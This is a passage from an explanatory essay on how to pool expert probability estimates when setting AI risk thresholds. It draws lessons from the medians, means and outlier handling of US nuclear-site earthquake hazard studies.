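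A decision by OpenAI in August 2026 shows how such a threshold works. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, although the assessment was still preliminary.

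One credible expert who thinks the model may have crossed the line could be enough to meet a "cannot rule out" standard, and confident sceptics could not outvote that expert unless they showed the concern to be mistaken. In this respect, the standard resembles taking the panel's highest answer rather than any average. It avoids the pooling problem but leaves open how small a possibility a company may ignore.

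The problem will recur if regulators adopt probability thresholds, because researchers in different fields already pool in different ways. The malware study reported arithmetic means of its experts' probabilities, while Righetti reported medians for biological attacks. Koessler and colleagues hope setting the same threshold for different dangers would lead companies to spend consistently on safety. If the cyber estimates are means and the biological ones are medians, a common threshold would usually be laxer for biology.

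Jackson and colleagues propose another approach, which treats each expert's confidence as the size of an imaginary data set. If an analyst adds the data sets together, the result is a linear pool in which the experts choose their own weights. Suppose one expert claims the equivalent of 10,000 observations for a risk of 0.01%, and another claims 100 observations for a risk of 1%. The combined data would contain two events in 10,100 observations, a risk of about 0.02%. The first expert would have almost all the weight, whether or not that confidence was deserved.

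### Fixing the rule along with the threshold

The simplest remedy is to choose the pooling rule when setting the threshold, before anyone has seen the experts' answers. How strict a 0.3% threshold is depends on the rule. For a large panel whose linear pool is 14 times its median, as in the earlier lognormal example, a limit of 0.3% on the linear pool is about as strict as a limit of 0.02% on the median.

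The written rule would also have to specify other details that can change the verdict, including who sits on the panel, what happens if someone drops out, which midpoint the median uses, how to treat zeros, and whether to add up attack routes before or after pooling. If the panel's membership weren't fixed, a developer that could no longer choose a favourable pooling rule could still influence the verdict by recruiting two more sceptics.

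The main drawback of choosing the rule in advance is that organisers often learn why experts disagree only after collecting their answers. Suppose the rule is the linear pool and D turns out to have misread the question. It is better to let D answer again, record the reason, and apply the linear pool with the new answer. Keeping the old answer would be foolish, and switching to the median would bring back the discretion that the rule was meant to remove.

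*Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) fixes its choice more cautiously. To estimate how well a security control works, it combines experts' answers in two linear pools, one weighted by self-rated expertise, and uses the lowest of the two means and two medians until observations are available. The equivalent for a risk threshold would be to use the highest of the three pools. This would prevent anyone from choosing a rule after seeing the answers, but either one very worried expert or a bare majority could then trigger the safeguards, so false alarms would be more common than under any single rule. It could also count caution twice, because the threshold may already include some.

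Reporting all three results takes little extra work and shows whether the choice of rule matters. If all three are on the same side of the threshold, the choice doesn't affect the decision. If they are on different sides, someone still has to decide. Going with two rules out of three would make little sense, because the rules summarize the same answers and agreement between two of them is not extra evidence. A split could instead trigger one of the intermediate steps that Koessler and colleagues describe, such as notifying the board or the regulator, or commissioning further tests from outside evaluators. On the AI panel, the developer would have to find out why D and E answer 1% before it could release the model.

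It is also worth reporting the share of experts above the threshold, which is 40% on the AI panel. Most readers will understand this figure more easily than an average of log odds. The median is above the threshold when the share exceeds a half, and the linear pool must be at least the share times the threshold, which here is 0.12%. A regulator worried about misses could require action when a third of the experts are above the threshold instead of a half. But an answer of 0.31% counts the same as one of 50%, and on a panel of five the share can only move in steps of 20 percentage points.

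Publishing the individual answers, without names, is most useful because a reader who distrusts the chosen rule can then apply another and see whether the verdict depends on one person. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* already includes such a list in an appendix. Developers could also include one in their risk reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for these reports and for external review of them. According to the company's log of policy changes, a trust that helps oversee it has been able to request a review since April. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI welcomes the reports but notes that they still rely largely on the company's own account of itself. A reviewer with the individual answers could recalculate all three pools in a few minutes.

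## How did earthquake hazard analysis deal with experts who differed by orders of magnitude?

Earthquake specialists dealt with the problem mainly by changing how they questioned experts, not by finding a better formula for averaging the answers. In the 1980s, two large studies of nuclear plant sites in the eastern United States gave broadly similar median risks but very different means. The Department of Energy first told its sites to use the medians, then later required means.

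### How a hazard curve works

A seismic hazard curve gives, for one site, the annual probability that ground shaking exceeds each level. Analysts often measure shaking by its peak acceleration, as a fraction of g, the acceleration due to gravity. Shaking above about 0.2 g can cause damage. To calculate one point on the curve, analysts list the kinds of earthquake that could affect the site, by size and distance, and add up their contributions:

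annual rate of shaking above a = Σ (earthquakes of this kind per year) × (chance that one of them causes shaking above a at the site)

Suppose a moderate earthquake happens nearby once in 1,000 years and has a 20% chance of shaking the site at more than 0.2 g, while a large, distant one happens once in 2,000 years and has a 10% chance. Shaking above 0.2 g then has an annual rate of 0.02% + 0.005%, or 1 in 4,000. For rates this low, the annual probability is almost equal to the rate.

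Both factors in the sum required expert judgment in the eastern United States, where large earthquakes are so rare that scientists understand their causes poorly. According to the National Research Council's *Introduction* to its review of the later reforms, the US Geological Survey prompted the two studies by advising that an earthquake like the one that devastated Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886 might strike elsewhere along the eastern seaboard. The annual probabilities that matter most for reactor safety are between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, far too low to estimate directly from historical records.

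### Two studies of the same sites

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory carried out one study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, and the Electric Power Research Institute carried out the other for utilities that owned the plants. The Commission's *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* (2012) describes how their methods differed. Livermore sent written questionnaires to two panels of experts, one on the sources of earthquakes and one on ground motion. It held no workshops and did not encourage the experts to discuss their answers. The Institute formed teams of a seismologist, a geologist and a geophysicist, gave them all the same database, and held workshops on the data and on rival hypotheses. Its own project staff handled ground motion.

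Both studies ranked the sites in roughly the same order, but Livermore's means were consistently higher, sometimes by orders of magnitude. Each mean is a linear pool because it averages the annual probabilities from all of a study's hazard curves at each level of shaking.

The Department of Energy (1992), which has its own nuclear sites, compared the studies for a standard on how to use them. It found that the medians at 0.2 g generally differed by less than a factor of two. But the National Research Council shows three example sites, and Livermore's median was well above the Institute's at two of them.

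Cornell (1991), in *An Interim Recommendation for DOE Use of the LLNL and EPRI Hazard*, attributes the gap between the means to the spread of estimates for rare events, which commonly cover two or more orders of magnitude and so have a long upper tail.

The Department measured the spread by dividing the 85th percentile by the median. If the estimates are lognormal, this ratio R gives the σ needed for the earlier large-panel formula, in which the mean is exp(σ²/2) times the median:

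σ = ln R ÷ 1.036

The 85th percentile of a bell curve is 1.036 standard deviations above the median. The first column below gives the Department's representative ratios at 0.2 g, and the other two follow from the formula.

| Study | 85th percentile ÷ median | Mean ÷ median | Percentile of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute | 3.5 | 2.1 | 73rd |
| Livermore without Expert 5 | 7.2 | 6.1 | 83rd |
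| Livermore with Expert 5 | 11.2 | 15 | 88th |

Even if the medians were identical, Livermore's mean would be about seven times the Institute's. The last figure in the table fits the Department's observation that Livermore's means generally lay above the 85th percentile. The approximation is rougher for the Institute, whose estimates had a long tail towards low probabilities.

### One curve in 2,750

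At Savannah River, a Department of Energy nuclear site in South Carolina, a few hazard curves contributed much of the mean. Livermore had calculated 2,750 curves for the site. According to a Department of Energy summary, consultants found that the highest curve alone contributed 13% of the mean, and that the highest 21, fewer than 1% of the curves, contributed about half.

The highest curve gave shaking above 0.25 g a 1 in 7.6 chance each year. If the 13% applies at that level, the mean was

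(1/7.6) ÷ 2,750 ÷ 0.13 ≈ 0.037% a year

and the top 21 curves accounted for about half of that. The consultants thought 1 in 7.6 extremely high given the region's history. A century without such shaking would cut this curve's weight more than a millionfold relative to a curve that gave the shaking almost no chance. The equally weighted mean made no such correction.

Some of the extreme curves came from very wide ranges for how often earthquakes occur. Another firm of consultants criticised the ranges of four of Livermore's seismicity experts as unrealistically large. The Department of Energy reports an extreme case in which one expert's range for the time between earthquakes above magnitude 5 near Charleston ran from 20 days to 2,290 years. The arithmetic mean of the two corresponding rates is one earthquake every 40 days, while their geometric mean is one every 11 years.

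The Nuclear Regulatory Commission identifies a subtler cause in how Livermore handled the two numbers that describe earthquake frequency. Seismologists usually write

log₁₀(earthquakes per year above magnitude m) = a − b × m

where a sets the overall level of activity and b sets how quickly earthquakes become rarer as magnitude rises. Data that support a higher a usually support a higher b as well. Suppose one fit gives a = 3 and b = 1, and another gives a = 2 and b = 0.8. Both imply 0.01 earthquakes a year above magnitude 5. But if a computer draws a and b independently, it will also pair a = 3 with b = 0.8, which implies 0.1 a year, and a = 2 with b = 1, which implies 0.001. The average of the four combinations is 0.03, three times the rate that both fits support. No expert needs to hold an extreme view for this to happen.

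The best-known cause was a member of Livermore's five-person ground-motion panel, called Expert 5 in the documents. His estimates were well outside the range of the other four and could dominate the highest percentiles, especially at sites on rock. He had combined a Californian relationship between felt intensity and acceleration with eastern data on how intensity fades with distance. Critics said the Californian relationship might not hold in the East, where ground motion can differ in frequency, duration and wave type. His model also generally did not match recordings of the 1988 Saguenay earthquake in Quebec, although no model matched them at every distance from 40 to 200 kilometres.

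Excluding Expert 5 lowers the ratio of the 85th percentile to the median from 11.2 to 7.2, which is still twice the Institute's ratio, so he accounts for only part of the difference.

### A substitute for the mean

A Department of Energy working group decided against using either study's mean curve as the hazard curve for design, or as the only one for risk assessments. The Department acknowledged that its doubts about the highest percentiles were controversial, but considered them serious enough that those percentiles should not dominate the choice. It also distrusted the Institute's mean, because some of the Institute's teams seemed to underestimate how often earthquakes happen and the Institute's three ground-motion models might understate the uncertainty.

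The group's substitute, which the Department of Energy sets out in the same standard, has four steps:

1. Take the median curve from each study, leaving Expert 5 out of Livermore's.
2. On each curve, find the acceleration that has the target annual probability.
3. Take the geometric mean of the two accelerations.
4. Multiply it by 1.65 for a target of 1 in 5,000, or by 1.80 for a target of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 500.

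If the two medians at 1 in 5,000 were 0.10 g and 0.14 g, their geometric mean would be 0.118 g, and the multiplication in the last step would raise it to 0.195 g. That multiplication allows for uncertainty and was meant to approximate a mean. Cornell's stated aim was to find the ground motion that corresponds to a target mean hazard. The group therefore accepted the mean as a goal but rejected the available estimates of it.

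Multiplying the acceleration by 1.65 raises the probability by a larger factor. If the annual probability of exceeding acceleration a is proportional to 1/a^2.5, for example, the median probability is multiplied by 1.65^2.5, or about 3.5. Using one factor everywhere ignores differences between sites, but Cornell found these fairly small. Within each study, the ratio of the 85th percentile to the median typically had a standard deviation of 15% to 30% across sites.

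Livermore meanwhile consulted its experts again for a new study of Savannah River. The seismicity experts narrowed most of their ranges, the ground-motion experts considered random variation explicitly, and Expert 5 changed his model. In preliminary results, the mean probability at 0.2 g fell by a factor of about eight. The Department of Energy judged that its correction, which left out Expert 5, matched the revised mean better than one that included him.

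An eightfold fall without any change in the pooling rule is strong evidence that the questioning affected the result, but weaker evidence that the new answers were right. Experts who narrow their ranges after criticism may have corrected mistakes, but they may also have become overconfident or given way to pressure.

Official accounts disagree about how much of the original gap remained. The National Research Council reports that better questioning reduced the gap from orders of magnitude to small factors, which the Council considered satisfactory agreement. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote in 2012 that Livermore's means stayed systematically higher at the probabilities most relevant to reactor safety.

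### Evaluators instead of advocates

In 1993 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Energy and the Electric Power Research Institute set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee. Some sponsors wanted it to resolve the differences between the two studies, but its seven members chose to write guidance for future ones. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) concludes that studies disagree mainly because of their procedures, not technical differences.

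The guidance changes the panel members' job from defending one model to assessing the whole range of models. For the most difficult questions, a small team runs the panel and takes responsibility for the combined result, while outside specialists argue for their own models. The panel members work from shared data, challenge one another in workshops, and see what their answers imply before settling on them. Each member then estimates how opinion is distributed across the wider community of informed specialists. The members must agree that the combined distribution represents that community, but they need not agree on a model.

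Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1998) say in *Use of Technical Expert Panels* that equal weights make sense if the experts are equally informed and credible, and either independent or about equally dependent. Independence is unrealistic for people with similar training, so the process is designed to make the experts equally dependent by giving them all the same information.

They define an outlier as an expert whose view is far from everyone else's and who cannot support it with data or reasoning that the others find solid. Their example is an expert who was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity would strike throughout the northeastern United States. On a panel of five, this expert has a fifth of the weight, but if the panel agrees that only one specialist in a hundred would share the view, the organisers can reduce the weight to one hundredth.

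Giving an outlier less weight can greatly change the result of a linear pool. If four experts estimate an annual probability of 0.01% and a fifth estimates 1%, equal weights give 0.208%. Reducing the fifth expert's weight to one hundredth of the total gives 0.020%.

The argument for the smaller weight is incomplete, because the share of specialists who hold a view is not the probability that it is right. Requiring that the outlier lack good evidence partly addresses this problem, but depends on the other experts recognising good evidence.

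The National Research Council's panel admired the process but was not sure that experts could judge what their whole community thinks. In its *Summary and Conclusions*, the panel also suggests that combining opinions by judgment may be at least as valid as using a formula. Using judgment lets organisers deal with an indefensible answer, but it also gives them the discretion that a fixed rule is meant to remove. The committee's main safeguards were written reasons and independent reviewers who followed the work as it happened.

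The method takes a lot of time and labour. A study of volcanic hazard at Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste repository in Nevada, used ten experts and took about two and a half years. For an earthquake study at the same site, the organisers handed out hats labelled "evaluator" and "proponent" to help people remember their roles.

### The dispute over means and percentiles

Better questioning of experts did not settle whether a decision should use the mean curve or a percentile such as the median. The case for the median is its stability. At Savannah River, deleting 21 of the 2,750 curves would halve the mean but hardly change the median. An engineer who suspects that those 21 curves are mistakes has good reason not to let them determine how strong a building must be.

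The National Research Council's *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a chapter of the same review, makes the most important objection. Percentile curves depend on how analysts divide uncertainty between chance and ignorance, and that division can be arbitrary. Suppose one analyst treats earthquakes as striking at random across a region, which gives a site a 0.1% annual risk. Another assumes that exactly one of ten faults is active, without knowing which. The site's annual risk is then 1% if the active fault is the nearest one and practically zero otherwise. Both analysts get a mean of 0.1%. The first has a single curve, so the median is also 0.1%, while the second has a median of practically zero. A rule that uses medians would therefore treat the same site very differently depending on which description the analyst chose.

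Defenders of the median can reply that a mean is only as reliable as its weights. If a computer has paired values of a and b that nobody believes in together, the mean still counts the resulting curve as a serious possibility. This is a good reason to find and remove the faulty curves, but a weaker reason to use the median permanently, because the median would also ignore a small but well-supported chance of a very high hazard.

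The National Research Council also rejects the stronger claim that decisions should always depend on the mean alone. Drawing on work by Veneziano, it says the mean is enough if it is likely to stay the same throughout a project's life. If new research could change the mean, the decision should allow for that, because strengthening a finished building costs far more than strengthening a design.

Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 and a planned plant's mean is 0.8 in 10,000. New research is equally likely to raise the mean to 1.2 in 10,000 or lower it to 0.4. Building the plant stronger would cost $30 million now, while a later retrofit would cost $100 million. The plant meets the limit today, but the expected cost of retrofitting is $50 million, so the owner should pay for the extra strength now.

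The Department of Energy eventually chose the mean hazard curve, which the 2002 reissue of its *Natural Phenomena Hazards Assessment Criteria* (1995) requires for design. The department cancelled its 1992 standard in October 2001, then removed the reference to that standard from the criteria and added one to the committee's report.

Mixing medians and means can also cause trouble when regulators compare facilities. Engineers designed the older American reactors without calculating how often an earthquake would exceed the design level. Later studies found that the median annual probability of exceeding it varied by nearly two orders of magnitude between plants. When a proposed store for spent fuel came before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for licensing, one objection was that the Commission's staff had misunderstood how median and mean probabilities relate at eastern reactors and at the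 store. A regulator can avoid such disputes by specifying the pooling rule when it sets the threshold.

### How far does the comparison with AI risk hold?

In the 2022 tournament, a few high forecasts accounted for much of the linear pool for AI risk, just as a few high hazard curves accounted for much of the mean at Savannah River. In both fields, an organiser should find out where the highest figures came from before acting on a mean.

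However, the earthquake analysts averaged something different from the AI panel's probabilities. Livermore's experts supplied inputs on earthquake frequency and ground motion, and the laboratory calculated the hazard from them. An extreme curve could therefore combine assumptions that no single expert would have accepted together. On the five-expert AI panel, D and E each gave 1% as an overall answer, which may be wrong but wasn't calculated by combining one expert's assumptions with another's.

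This difference weakens the main argument on each side. The objection to percentile curves has little force against a median of the experts' answers if each expert has already averaged over their own uncertainty. The National Research Council similarly notes that each expert's hazard curve is that expert's own mean, so it does not depend on how the expert divides uncertainty between chance and ignorance. The Council suggests showing decision-makers how these means vary from expert to expert.

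Justifying the mean of people's overall judgments also requires assuming that their disagreement is a mixture, an assumption that isn't needed when averaging hazard over rival models.

Earthquake specialists also have more data than AI researchers to check their models against. They can compare predicted earthquake rates with historical records, and predicted shaking with instrument readings from events such as Saguenay. These checks cannot confirm a probability of 1 in 100,000, but they can show that a predicted rate of one earthquake every 20 days is absurd. AI researchers can test some parts of a risk estimate, such as whether language models help novices with laboratory work. They have much less evidence about how many people would attempt an attack, or how often an attack would cause a catastrophe.

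Shared data may also explain why discussion brought the earthquake experts closer together. The National Research Council reports broad consensus on ground-motion modelling by the end of the committee's second workshop on the subject. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts of existential risk. The exercises also differed in other ways, such as the much broader questions the forecasters had to answer, so an AI panel with a trained facilitator and narrower questions might do better.

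The committee's treatment of outliers is the hardest part to apply elsewhere. If organisers decided that only 5% of informed specialists shared D and E's view, they could cut the pair's combined weight from 40% to 5%, and the linear pool would fall from 0.416% to 0.075%. But they would first have to decide who counts as informed, because a view that looks like an outlier among superforecasters can be common among AI experts.

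Feedback is much easier to adopt. Livermore's experts received only limited information about what their inputs implied for the final hazard. A team that builds an AI risk estimate from separate steps can calculate the annual probability each expert's answers imply and show it to that expert before pooling. An expert whose answers imply a catastrophe every few years can then correct a mistake or explain why the figure is right.
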